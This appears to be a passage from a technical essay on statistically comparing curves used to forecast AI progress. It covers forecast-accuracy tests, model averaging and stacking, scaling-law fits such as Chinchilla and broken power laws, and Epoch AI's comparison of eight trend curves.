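$$\text{DM}=\frac{\sqrt P\,\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V}},\qquad \hat V=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,$$

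where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the estimated covariance between differences $j$ cutoffs apart. The original test treats the forecasts as given, whether they came from a formula or from someone's judgement. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) remark that it would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgemental forecasts, because such data are scarce.

Forecasts from fitted curves also contain estimation error. In 1996 West derived the extra variance this adds to the average loss. With an expanding window, the part due purely to estimation is proportional to

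$$2\left[1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}\right],\qquad \pi=\frac{P}{R},$$

where $R$ is the number of observations in the first fit. The factor is 0.61 when there are as many forecasts as initial observations, and 0.09 when there are a tenth as many. Corradi and Swanson show that, whatever the ratio, the correction disappears in large samples if the forecaster fits and scores the curves with the same loss, as in the Rivers and Vuong test.

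West's theory fails for nested models because the variance is zero when the two models' best-fitting members coincide, as in Vuong's test. Clark and McCracken derived the non-normal distributions that apply instead, with critical values from simulation or a bootstrap. The test is one-sided because the larger model can't be worse than the smaller one when both are at their best parameter values.

A variant by Clark and West subtracts the squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error, to compensate for the noise in its extra parameters. Suppose the straight line forecasts 150, the two-segment line forecasts 153, and the result is 151. The squared errors are 1 and 4, so the straight line did better. Subtracting the squared gap of 9 changes the 4 to $4-9=-5$, and the observation then favours the two-segment line, because the result was on its side of 150. This is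 reasonable evidence that growth has changed pace, but a poor reason to use the two-segment forecast, since its actual error was larger.

*Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Overlapping Models* (Clark and McCracken, 2011) offers a two-step test and a bootstrap for overlapping models, such as the two-segment line and the quadratic. Its assumptions exclude series with time trends, however, so the theory does not directly cover curves fitted to release dates.

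### From models to forecasting methods

West's test compares two models at their best-fitting parameters, which a forecaster would need unlimited data to know. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argued that someone choosing a forecast needs to compare the models as actually fitted. Their null hypothesis is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_{t+1}-f(\hat\theta_t)\big)^2-\big(y_{t+1}-g(\hat\gamma_t)\big)^2\;\Big|\;\mathcal F_t\Big]=0,$$

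where $\hat\theta_t$ and $\hat\gamma_t$ are the estimates available at time $t$ and $\mathcal F_t$ is everything known then. In words, nothing known today helps predict which forecast will be more accurate. They call the object of comparison a forecasting method. It includes the curve, the way of fitting it and the choice of how much old data to use. An exponential fitted to all of METR's horizons and one fitted only to those since 2024 are the same model but different methods.

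This change can reverse the answer. In the earlier example, reasoning models were 0.4 ECI points above the old trend, but estimating that jump from 15 models made forecasts worse. Given enough data, West's test would favour the curve with the jump, because that is the true form, while Giacomini and White's could favour the method that ignores it. Their approach also handles nested models and allows the data-generating process to change over time.

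Giacomini and White's theory requires that estimation error not vanish as data accumulate, so it limits the window's length and excludes expanding windows. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found in simulations that the test of equal average accuracy rejected a true hypothesis far too often with a fixed window, and that more data generally made this worse. With rolling windows, the false-rejection rate was much closer to the intended 5% for one-step forecasts but reached 20% for longer ones. The test generally detected real differences less than 20% of the time, except in the largest samples. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, also argues that the conditional null hypothesis is very unlikely to hold exactly. AI forecasters should adopt Giacomini and White's question, but their test will rarely answer it with 15 models.

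### Why overlapping forecasts share their errors

Suppose a measure drifts away from its trend through independent monthly shocks of equal variance. The error of a twelve-month forecast is the sum of twelve shocks. Forecasts made in January and February share eleven of them, so their errors have a correlation of $11/12$, or 0.92. The correlation reaches zero only when the forecasts start twelve months apart. More generally, Ashley notes that even optimal forecasts $h$ steps ahead have correlated errors when they are made up to $h-1$ steps apart.

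With monthly data on OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, nine one-year forecasts made from March to November 2025 would all have missed the break of February 2026. A curve that happened to bend the right way would win nine comparisons, which might look like overwhelming evidence even though all nine misses come from one event.

The variance formula in the Diebold–Mariano test allows for this dependence, but in short series it can give a negative estimate, which is impossible for a variance. For two-step forecasts with error differences of 3, 1, 3 and 1, the deviations from the average are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so $\hat\gamma_0=1$ and $\hat\gamma_1=-0.75$. The estimated variance is $\hat\gamma_0+2\hat\gamma_1=1-1.5=-0.5$. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that negative estimates are frequent for multi-step forecasts in samples of realistic size, and compared alternatives that always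 give positive estimates.

Bürkner and colleagues suggest computing the standard error more simply, from only every $M$th value, so that the forecast periods do not overlap. The remaining values are few and still share some fitting data.

### How far ahead the evidence reaches

Take a record that runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, with the first 18 months reserved for fitting. Even if a new measurement arrived every month, the record would allow only these tests:

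| Forecast distance | Monthly cutoffs | Periods that do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21 | 4 |
| 12 months | 15 | 2 |
| 24 months | 3 | 1 |
| 36 months | 0 | 0 |

If two curves were equally accurate, one or the other would still win all four six-month periods by luck 12.5% of the time. At two years there is only one independent result, and at three years there are none. Epoch AI's comparison of eight forms, which uses six months as its main distance, therefore cannot directly test forecasts for 2030.

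A method that forecasts well six months ahead won't necessarily do so over longer periods, because different errors grow at different rates. Suppose progress is accelerating and method A ignores this, so it misses by $2u^2$ ECI points after $u$ years. Method B has the right shape but estimates the current slope with a standard error of 3 points a year, so its typical miss is $3u$ points. At six months, A's expected squared error is 0.25 and B's is 2.25. The two are equal at 18 months, and by three years A's is 324 and B's is 81. More six-month tests would only make the forecaster more certain that A is better at six months.

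If a curve accurately predicts held-out results six months ahead, that supports using it for forecasts of about six months, as long as the next six months resemble the ones tested. For longer forecasts, a forecaster should test the curves' predictions as far ahead as the data allow, even though the result will be noisy.

### When no curve wins

If the tests can't separate the curves, a forecaster can combine them. **Bayesian model averaging** gives each model a weight proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, the probability it gave to the observed data before seeing any of them. Bürkner and colleagues point out that the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

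$$\log p(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

which is the leave-future-out score for one step ahead, starting with no data. The weights therefore reflect a record of short-range forecasts, including early ones that depend heavily on the priors. They do not measure how well a model forecasts several years ahead.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, call model averaging flawed when none of the candidates is the true process, which is surely the case for AI trends. The weights can become extreme by chance. Suppose two wrong models are equally good, and their log scores differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 per observation. After 200 independent observations, the total difference has a standard deviation of 5.7. A difference of that size gives odds of nearly 300 to 1 in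 favor of the model that happened to score higher.

Yao and colleagues recommend **stacking**, which scores the combination instead of each model separately. It chooses non-negative weights $w_k$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k\big(y_i\mid y_{-i}\big),$$

where $y_{-i}$ is all the data except observation $i$. For a forecast, leave-future-out densities should replace these leave-one-out ones. There is also a version for single-number forecasts, which minimises the squared error of the weighted average. If one curve is always a point too high and another always a point too low, it gives each half the weight and the errors cancel.

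*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) gives each model more weight for the inputs where it predicts better. If the weights depend on the date, a forecaster has to extrapolate them as well as the curves. Even constant weights are hard to estimate from only a handful of independent forecast periods, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

### Equal weights, different dates

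Suppose the best model's time horizon is now 16 hours. One curve is an exponential that doubles every four months, and the other is a logistic with the same early growth rate and a ceiling of 200 hours. The two curves have never differed by more than 9%, well within METR's measurement error. If the exponential curve's total log score on past forecasts is higher by 0.2, then weighting each curve by e raised to its score, with equal prior probabilities, gives the exponential $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or 55%, and the logistic 45%. Stacking wouldn't clearly favor either curve, because any mixture of two nearly identical forecasts scores about the same.

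| Horizon | Exponential (weight 55%) | Logistic (weight 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| A working week, 40 hours | 5 months | 6 months |
| A working month, 167 hours | 14 months | 23 months |
| A working year, 2,000 hours | 28 months | Never |

The choice of curve hardly affects the forecast for the working week, but it determines the forecast for the working year. At 28 months, the exponential forecasts 2,048 hours and the logistic 184. Their weighted average is about 1,200 hours, or about 690 if the forecaster averages logarithms, and neither figure is close to either curve's forecast.

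A median is no safer, because a small change in a curve's score can change it greatly. If we ignore the uncertainty within each curve, there is a 55% chance of a 2,000-hour horizon by month 28, so the median date is month 28. If the logistic had scored 0.2 higher, the chance would be 45%, and the median forecast would be that the horizon never reaches 2,000 hours.

### A prior on the ceiling

The example fixed the ceiling at 200 hours, but in practice the data constrain it only weakly, so the long-range forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's prior. A prior that spreads the ceiling evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 hours to 1 million gives a 33% chance that the ceiling is below 2,000 hours. Extending the upper limit to 100 million lowers this to 22%. Spreading the ceiling evenly in hours, from 100 to 1 million, lowers it to 0.2%, which nearly rules out a plateau within the range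 that matters, even though this prior might look neutral. Data from far below the ceiling would change these figures only slightly.

The prior on the ceiling also affects the weights. If it puts most of its probability on distant ceilings, the logistic makes nearly the same predictions as the exponential for the observed dates. The two marginal likelihoods are then almost equal, so the model weights stay close to the values the forecaster first gave them. A forecaster who uses these weights should therefore state both that prior and the prior probability that there is no ceiling.

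### Does averaging hide the disagreement?

There is a good argument for averaging. If forecasts $\hat y_k$ have weights $w_k$ and average $\bar y$, then for any outcome $y$

$$(\bar y-y)^2=\sum_k w_k(\hat y_k-y)^2-\sum_k w_k(\hat y_k-\bar y)^2.$$

The squared error of a weighted average of the curves' forecasts is never larger than the weighted average of their individual squared errors, and the improvement is greatest when the forecasts disagree most. Someone who must give a single number and is scored on squared error therefore does better with the average than by picking a curve at random with the same weights.

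But a single average hides the disagreement between the curves. The 690 hours in the example could also have come from two curves that both forecast about 690. Publishing the full mixture of distributions, and not only its mean or median, keeps the two peaks visible. A table of each functional form's dates and weight is easier to read and lets readers substitute their own weights.

The spread of forecasts across forms covers only the curves on the list, so it is not a confidence interval. Including several versions of one idea can also make the forecasts seem to agree more than they do. Adding three more exponentials with different start dates to the example and weighting all five curves equally would cut the logistic's weight to 20%, without any new evidence against a ceiling.

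## Do scaling laws in training compute give a clearer answer?

Training compute is easier to study than release dates because researchers can make their own data. They can choose the sizes of the training runs in advance, repeat a run with a new random seed to measure its noise, and hold out the largest runs to test curves fitted to the smaller ones. This lets them test extrapolation without waiting years for the result.

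However, Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that a fit holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe. Companies change all of these between models, which is one possible cause of a break like OpenAI's in 2026. A curve that accurately predicts larger runs of today's recipe may therefore still give wrong predictions for models trained with next year's recipe.

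### The Chinchilla fit

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with a language model called Chinchilla. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Training takes roughly $C=6ND$ arithmetic operations. If a researcher always picks the $N$ and $D$ that give the lowest loss for the budget, the formula becomes a power law with a floor in compute:

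$$L(C)=E+K\,C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

where $K$ is a constant. With the published exponents, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, the combined exponent is 0.154, so ten times the compute removes 30% of the gap above the floor.

Researchers usually fit such formulas to the logarithm of the loss and tend to replace the squared error with the **Huber loss**, which limits the influence of outlying runs. If $r$ is the predicted log loss minus the observed one, a run adds

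$$\ell(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le\tau\\ \tau\,(|r|-\tfrac12\tau) & |r|>\tau\end{cases}$$

to the total. Bryant and Liu set $\tau=0.05$. A run that misses by 0.2 then adds 0.009, where half the squared error would have added 0.020. They start the search for the best parameters from 30 random points, because an optimiser can get stuck at a set of values that only looks best locally.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula as one of three ways to find the best balance between model parameters and tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-examined it in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found that its published estimates disagreed with the other two methods, fitted the reconstructed data badly, and had implausibly narrow confidence intervals. These problems came from the fitting and are little evidence about the functional form. Someone comparing the published curve with a rival could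 have blamed the form for a mistake in estimating its parameters.

One of the other methods has a small error of its own. Researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to the loss against $\ln N$, and read off the minimum. But the Chinchilla formula is not symmetric around its minimum unless $\alpha=\beta$. If the sizes are spread evenly from a factor $R$ below the best size to a factor $R$ above it, the parabola overshoots the best $\ln N$ by about

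$$\frac{(\alpha-\beta)(\ln R)^2}{10}.$$

With $R=10$ and the published exponents, the estimated best size is 3% too large. More runs would not reduce this error, because it remains even when the data contain no noise.

### Why the floor is hard to estimate

A lower estimate of the floor $E$ can be offset by a smaller exponent. The lower floor leaves a larger gap for the power law to describe, and the smaller exponent then gives almost the same curve over a limited range of compute. For example, the table compares $1.7+x^{-0.15}$ with $1.4+1.3\,x^{-0.1051}$, where $x$ is compute relative to the smallest run.

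| Compute | Floor 1.7 | Floor 1.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.408 | 2.421 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 2.201 | 2.201 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 1.951 | 1.894 | 0.057 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.826 | 1.704 | 0.122 |

Suppose the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.01. By the formula used earlier for trends, a researcher who keeps the wrong floor but refits the other two parameters would need about 200 runs with compute between 1 and 100 to detect the mistake with 80% power. The refitted curve would miss a single run at 10,000 by more than five standard deviations.

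The same thing happens with real data. Bryant and Liu fitted a more flexible formula to the Chinchilla runs and estimated the loss floor at 1.459, with a 95% interval from 0.422 to 1.879. Yet the formula's typical error was only 0.8% on the held-out runs that used the most compute. A researcher can therefore predict the next few runs well without knowing where the loss will level off.

### Four forms scored on larger runs

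Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, objected that most scaling-law papers reported the parameters that best fitted the data and never checked how well those parameters extrapolated. They compared four forms of scaling law, named M1 to M4. The table also includes the broken power law, which came later that year.

| Name | Form | Contains |
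|---|---|---|
| M1 | $L=A\,x^{-\alpha}$ | |
| M2 | $L=E+A\,x^{-\alpha}$ | M1 |
| M3 | $L=A\,(1/x+\gamma)^{\alpha}$ | M1 |
| M4 | $(L-E)/(L_0-L)^{\kappa}=A\,x^{-\alpha}$ | M1 and M2 |
| Broken power law | $L=E+A\,x^{-\alpha}\prod_i\big(1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\big)^{-c_if_i}$ | M1 and M2 |

$L$ can be a loss or an error rate, and $x$ is the number of training examples processed, which is proportional to compute for a network of fixed size. M2 and M3 are overlapping models, since both include the plain power law. M4 adds $L_0$, the loss from random guessing, and reduces to M2 when $\kappa=0$.

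M4 is meant for curves that start flat. A network trained on very little data does no better than guessing. With more data it improves quickly, and only later follows a power law. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed this with a simulated classification problem in which 20% of the labels were wrong, so they knew the lowest possible error. M2 recovered the right curve only when they dropped the smaller datasets, while M4 worked with all of them.

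They then took 72 learning curves from image classification, five from machine translation, five from language modelling and ten from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks. They generally fitted each form to the half of the range with fewer training examples and scored it on the other half by the root-mean-square error in the logarithm, where 0.05 means a typical miss of about 5%. M4 extrapolated best on more than 70% of the image tasks. M2 and M4 did best on language modelling, and M3 and M4 did best on BIG-Bench.

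One of their image networks shows the trade-off between floor and exponent. Using results from up to 500 million examples, they drew five M2 curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, and the curves nearly coincided. An exponent of 0.24 fitted those results best, but 0.40 best predicted the results between 1 and 2 billion examples. A larger exponent goes with a higher floor here, so the best-fitting curve overestimated the benefit of more data.

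### Broken power laws

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly. On a log-log plot, it looks like a line with bends. Each bend has a position $d_i$, a change of slope $c_i$ and a smoothness $f_i$, so a curve with $n$ bends has $3+3n$ parameters. They chose $n$ by holding out the largest-scale points available for fitting and picking the value that predicted them best.

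On the same benchmark, the broken power law extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 image tasks (69.44%). M4 won 10, M3 seven, M2 three and M1 two. The broken power law also won 15 of the 20 language tasks. M4's share of the image tasks fell from over 70% to 14% because the comparison now included a stronger form, so win rates from papers that test different sets of forms are not comparable.

The 72 tasks are also far from independent. They come from six networks, each tested on four image collections with three different numbers of examples per class. Going by the errors Caballero and colleagues list, the broken power law beats M4 on 55 of the 72 tasks. Its wins per network, out of 12 tasks each, are 11, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 6. It therefore leads on five networks and ties on one, which falls just short of significance at the 5% level, as in the earlier case of five companies. The evidence favours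 the broken power law, but much less strongly than a 55 to 17 result would if the tasks were independent.

Its errors can also be large. On five Caltech101 tasks, its error was 15% to 21%, compared with 8% to 14% for the plain power law. The extra parameters apparently fitted bends that did not continue.

Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of their method on a small transformer learning four-digit addition. The loss starts to fall steeply at about 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, yet they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included datasets of at least 720 examples. In a simulation with no noise, they still needed results from datasets of about 415 examples, right next to the bend. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Planned runs therefore solve the shortage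 of data points but cannot reveal a break at a scale nobody has tried.

They still think some variant of their form is fairly likely to be the true one for many neural networks. This is hard to test because the form can approximate any smooth curve if it has enough bends.

### A forecaster trained on invented curves

All these forms give a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, used a Bayesian approach whose prior is a program that generates curves. They generated 1.6 million synthetic curves from M3 and M4 segments, some with one to three breaks and some that rise for a while before falling again, and trained a transformer to predict the hidden end of each curve from its beginning. Given the beginning of a real curve, the transformer returns a probability distribution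 for the later points in one step, without anyone having to choose a form or a number of breaks.

They tested it on the 92 curves from the earlier benchmark, 24 from small nanoGPT language models, 192 from a collection of language-model runs called ColPret, and 16 with "double descent", where the error falls, rises, then falls again. The table gives the average extrapolation errors.

| Form | Image (72) | Language (44) | ColPret (192) | Double descent (16) |
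|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| M2 | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| M3 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| M4 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Broken power law | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Trained network | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

The ColPret figure for M2 leaves out a few fits that failed. The network has the lowest average error in every column. The broken power law did best on most of the image tasks, but its average error on them is only slightly lower than M4's, and its average error on ColPret is the highest of all.

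The network's advantage depends partly on who fitted the broken power law. Lee and colleagues' averages for the original benchmark match the errors Caballero and colleagues listed for M1 to M4, but are higher for the broken power law. On the image tasks, the 2022 fits average 0.032 and the 2025 fits 0.041, so using the 2022 fits shrinks the network's advantage from 31% to about 11%. On the five translation curves, the 2022 fits average 0.010, well below the network's 0.025. The same functional form can thus have nearly twice the error on the same data when another team fits it, a difference as large as many of the differences between forms.

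Lee and colleagues also scored the predicted distributions by their average log density. On the image tasks the network reached 3.33, against 3.02 for the best conventional Bayesian fit, which used M4. But when the visible part of a synthetic training curve ends on a falling segment, the hidden part never contains another break. Lee and colleagues excluded these breaks because they are nearly impossible to predict and would make the forecasts very wide. The network's intervals are therefore valid only if the trend doesn't break again, and in their double-descent examples the network failed when it saw only the first fall.

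### Saturating forms for limited data

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once. Bryant and Liu wanted a form that also works when data are scarce and the model goes through them many times. With $D$ as the number of distinct examples and $T$ as the number processed, counting repeats, their form is

$$L=\frac{E+L_0h}{1+h},$$

where $h$ is a sum of three terms. The term $aN^{-\alpha}$ stands for a model that is too small, $bT^{-\beta}$ for training that is too short, and $cN^{\gamma}D^{-\delta}$ for a model so large for its data that it memorises them. When $h$ is large, the loss levels off at $L_0$, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens this is $\ln 32{,}000\approx10.4$. When $h$ is small and memorising is negligible, a single pass through the data gives nearly the Chinchilla formula.

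They fitted six forms to nine sets of runs, four of their own and five from published language-model studies. They tested the forms twice on each set, once holding out roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute and once those with the most distinct data. Their form had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On the Chinchilla runs with the most compute, its error was 0.8%, against 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula and 1.5% for the next-best form, Farseer, which has nine parameters. It did badly on the runs with the most compute from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, with an error of 18%, against 8% for a 2023 formula for repeated data.

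The comparison with the Chinchilla formula is fair and reasonably convincing. The comparisons with M4 and the broken power law are neither, because Bryant and Liu fitted those forms to a single variable but used them to predict runs that differ in both model size and data. Their version of M4 also fixes $\kappa$ at 1, so it no longer includes M2 as a special case. Their own form reduces to this restricted M4 when $h$ has only one term.

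Their significance test doesn't work either. They drew 200 random resamples of the training runs, refitted their form and a competitor to each, and counted how often theirs predicted the held-out runs better. They then treated the 200 results as independent. Against one competitor, their form won in 62% of resamples, which gives a $p$-value just under 0.001. With 2,000 resamples, the same 62% would give a $p$-value below $10^{-20}$ without a single new training run. They also didn't resample the held-out runs, whose small number is the main source of doubt.

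### When the best fit gives the worse forecast

Some recent studies still choose a form by how well it fits. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven datasets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials and three random starts for each. They compared four forms by the AICc, a version of the AIC with a heavier penalty for parameters in small samples. A broken power law scored best for dataset size, with an exponent that rose from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42 at a break between 27,000 and 52,000 materials. A power law with a floor scored best for the number of network parameters.

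If that break is real, a power law fitted below it could overestimate the loss at 160,000 materials by up to about 45%. But Großmann and colleagues had no larger dataset to test the steeper slope on, and seven points are few for locating a break. For networks with about a million parameters, a simple power law described the effect of more data, and the break reappeared only in larger networks.

A toy study by Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, shows how far a good fit and a good forecast can diverge. It concerns programs that discover mathematical rules, and the quantity on the vertical axis is the number of rules found, so it is not evidence about training compute. The rivals were a power law and a saturating version of it,

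$$S(t)=\frac{a\,t^{k}}{1+\mu\,t^{k}},$$

which contains the power law as the case $\mu=0$. (A third form, a stretched exponential, rarely won.) Rovai ran five programs for 500 rounds each. Fitted to all 500 rounds, the saturating form had the best AIC for all five.

Rovai then fitted the curves to the first 100 rounds and forecast the other 400. The power law forecast better in all five cases, with errors of 11 to 130 rules, against 78 to 504 for the saturating form. Yet the saturating form had the better AIC on the first 100 rounds in three of the five cases. Its extra parameter fitted a slight early bend, which made its forecasts level off far too soon.

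On real data, the form that forecast better varied from case to case. For the number of files added to Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, Rovai fitted both forms to 30 months of data and forecast the next 30. The saturating form had about a seventh of the power law's error. For contributions to a similar library, Mathematical Components, the power law's error was 67 times smaller than the saturating form's. There were fitting problems here too. On all 60 months of Mathlib data, the saturating form reached an $R^2$ of only 0.023, against 0.974 for the power law. The saturating form includes the power law as a special case and should fit at least as well, so the optimiser must have failed.

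### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

Benchmark scores need separate treatment because they are bounded at both ends. A **link function** converts an unlimited quantity such as capability into a score. The sigmoid behind the ECI is one example, and for a test where guessing scores $g$ it becomes

$$\text{score}=g+(1-g)\,\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

Ho and colleagues leave out $g$ and start from an even simpler assumption, that a score rises roughly in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100% and stays flat at those limits. They use the sigmoid as a smooth approximation to this clipped-linear link.

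The two links are hard to tell apart. If $\alpha_b=1$, a clipped line with slope 0.18 stays within about 6 percentage points of the sigmoid. The gap is largest at the line's two corners. At the upper corner, the line reaches 100% while the sigmoid predicts 94%. Sampling noise at that level is about 1 point on a 500-question test, so a few strong models would seem to be enough to decide between the links if the test had no faulty questions. But Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, so a model stuck at 94% may be evidence of a smooth link or of 30 faulty questions.

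The low end of the curve matters more for forecasts. On a sigmoid with $\alpha_b=1$, a score of 1% puts a model 4.6 capability units below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 2% puts it 3.9 below. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, one more correct answer out of 100 makes the predicted date of a 50% score 1.3 years earlier. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the available scores lie on this flat part of the curve.

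No link removes the differences between kinds of ability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted sigmoids reach an average $R^2$ of 0.81, but Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Both results come from the data used to fit the curves, so predictions for new models would probably be worse.

Tests of predicting scores from scale are less encouraging than tests of predicting loss. Caballero and colleagues used published results for eight sizes of GPT-3, fitted their curve to the seven smaller models, and predicted the largest, which is more than ten times the size of the next largest. The predictions they show are accurate, but they chose those examples because the results varied little from run to run, and they say that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points.

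The error measure can also make such predictions look better than they are. The BIG-Bench comparisons use the logarithm of the error rate. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, its error rate only falls from 98% to 96%, so a forecast that missed the doubling would be off by 0.02. In log-odds, the same miss would be 0.71. Even the plain power law has an average error of 0.015 on those ten curves, which would be a poor forecast for low scores.

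Some forecasters avoid part of the problem by predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. This works only if the relationship between loss and score stays fixed over time. Among Ivanov's open-weight models, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at the same loss, which suggests that the relationship changes.

### How far the held-out runs reach

Held-out runs have settled, at least for language, that a power law extrapolates better with a floor than without one. Adding the floor cut extrapolation error on all ten translation and language-modelling curves in the 2022 benchmark, by a factor of 3 to 24. A plain power law is therefore a poor choice for extrapolating language-model loss over a wide range. For image classification, the lower half of the data was much less informative. On 17 of the 18 ImageNet tasks, the plain power law (M1) and the version with a floor (M2) have identical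 errors, as they would if every fitted floor were zero, and both extrapolated badly.

M4 and M2 remain tied on language-model loss. Their errors are identical for four of the five model sizes, presumably because the best $\kappa$ was zero, which reduces M4 to M2. The extra flexibility of M4 and the broken power law helps mainly on image classification and on other curves that start flat or bend.

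Most of these tests cover short distances. The 2022 benchmark extrapolates over at most one doubling of training data beyond the fitted range. In the earlier example, the curves with floors of 1.7 and 1.4 differ by only 0.3% when compute goes from 100 to 200, and by 3% at 10,000, so a test over one doubling could easily favour the wrong floor. Caballero and colleagues show accurate predictions at scales over 100,000 times larger than the fitted data, but these are individual examples that don't show the competing forms for comparison.

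Anyone who can pay for the runs can do longer tests. The models Bryant and Liu trained themselves took about $6\times10^{18}$ operations in total, millions of times less than a single frontier model. The companies that train frontier models could hold out runs much closer to the scale forecasters care about, but they rarely publish the results.

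## Do comparisons of trends over time pick a winner?

No published comparison of trends over time singles out one curve. The most thorough gives fair evidence that progress has sped up on three measures, but it doesn't show which curve describes the faster progress. These comparisons can use only the models that companies released, so researchers can't collect more data points for a past year such as 2023.

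### Epoch AI's eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether AI capabilities had recently accelerated, and fitted eight curves to each of four measures.

| Curve | Formula or rule | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a+bt$ | 2 |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two segments if the data justify a break | 2 or 4 |
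| Log-augmented linear | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$, with $c\ge0$ | 3 |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$, with $c\ge0$ | 3 |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | 4 |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$, with $c>0$ | 3 |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | 3 |

The piecewise curve includes a break only if adding one improves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which, like the AIC, balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. On a rising series, the last five curves can only be straight or accelerate, and none of the eight has a ceiling. The comparison therefore tests for acceleration and can't detect an approaching plateau.

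The four measures were the ECI (extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022), the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indexes that Epoch built. One index combines individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a school competition. The other uses WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning coding tasks, and corrects for guessing and for tasks on which no model can reach 100%.

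Epoch AI also prepared each series in four ways. The first keeps only models that set a record on release, and the second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the records into daily values, either by carrying the current record forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight lines stop a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, but they can bring later data into the fit. If the record is 150 in January and 156 in July, the interpolated value for April is 153, which depends on the July record. A fair backtest would have to rebuild the series at every cutoff using only the data available by then, and Epoch doesn't describe doing this.

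Epoch fitted the curves by unweighted least squares and scored them using expanding windows. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each cutoff, Epoch computed the root-mean-square error on the next point and on all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having decided beforehand that the six-month error would be the main score. That score covers every model released in the six months after the cutoff, so if releases are evenly spaced, the typical forecast reaches only about three months ahead. Between the first cutoff and the study's publication, there were four separate six-month periods for METR's horizons, three each for the ECI and mathematics, and two for WeirdML.

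The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML a single straight line did best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break. These broad conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data, which is some reassurance that they don't depend on the preparation. But all four versions use the same AI models, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

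### How stable is the ranking?

Epoch AI tested which curves came close to the best one by dropping one observation at a time and checking whether the ranking changed. For daily series, it dropped blocks of 10% of the data instead. A curve counted among the "best-performing" fits if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, so one reversal is enough when there are 20 observations or fewer.

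Epoch calls this approximate, and not a formal test, for good reason. The check measures how much the result depends on any single observation, which is usually far less than it would vary in a new sample. If we drop observation $i$ from an average of $n$ error differences, the average moves by

$$\frac{\bar\xi-\xi_i}{n-1}.$$

If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1, then for 15 models these movements have a standard deviation of 0.07. The average has a standard error of 0.26, which is 3.6 times as large.

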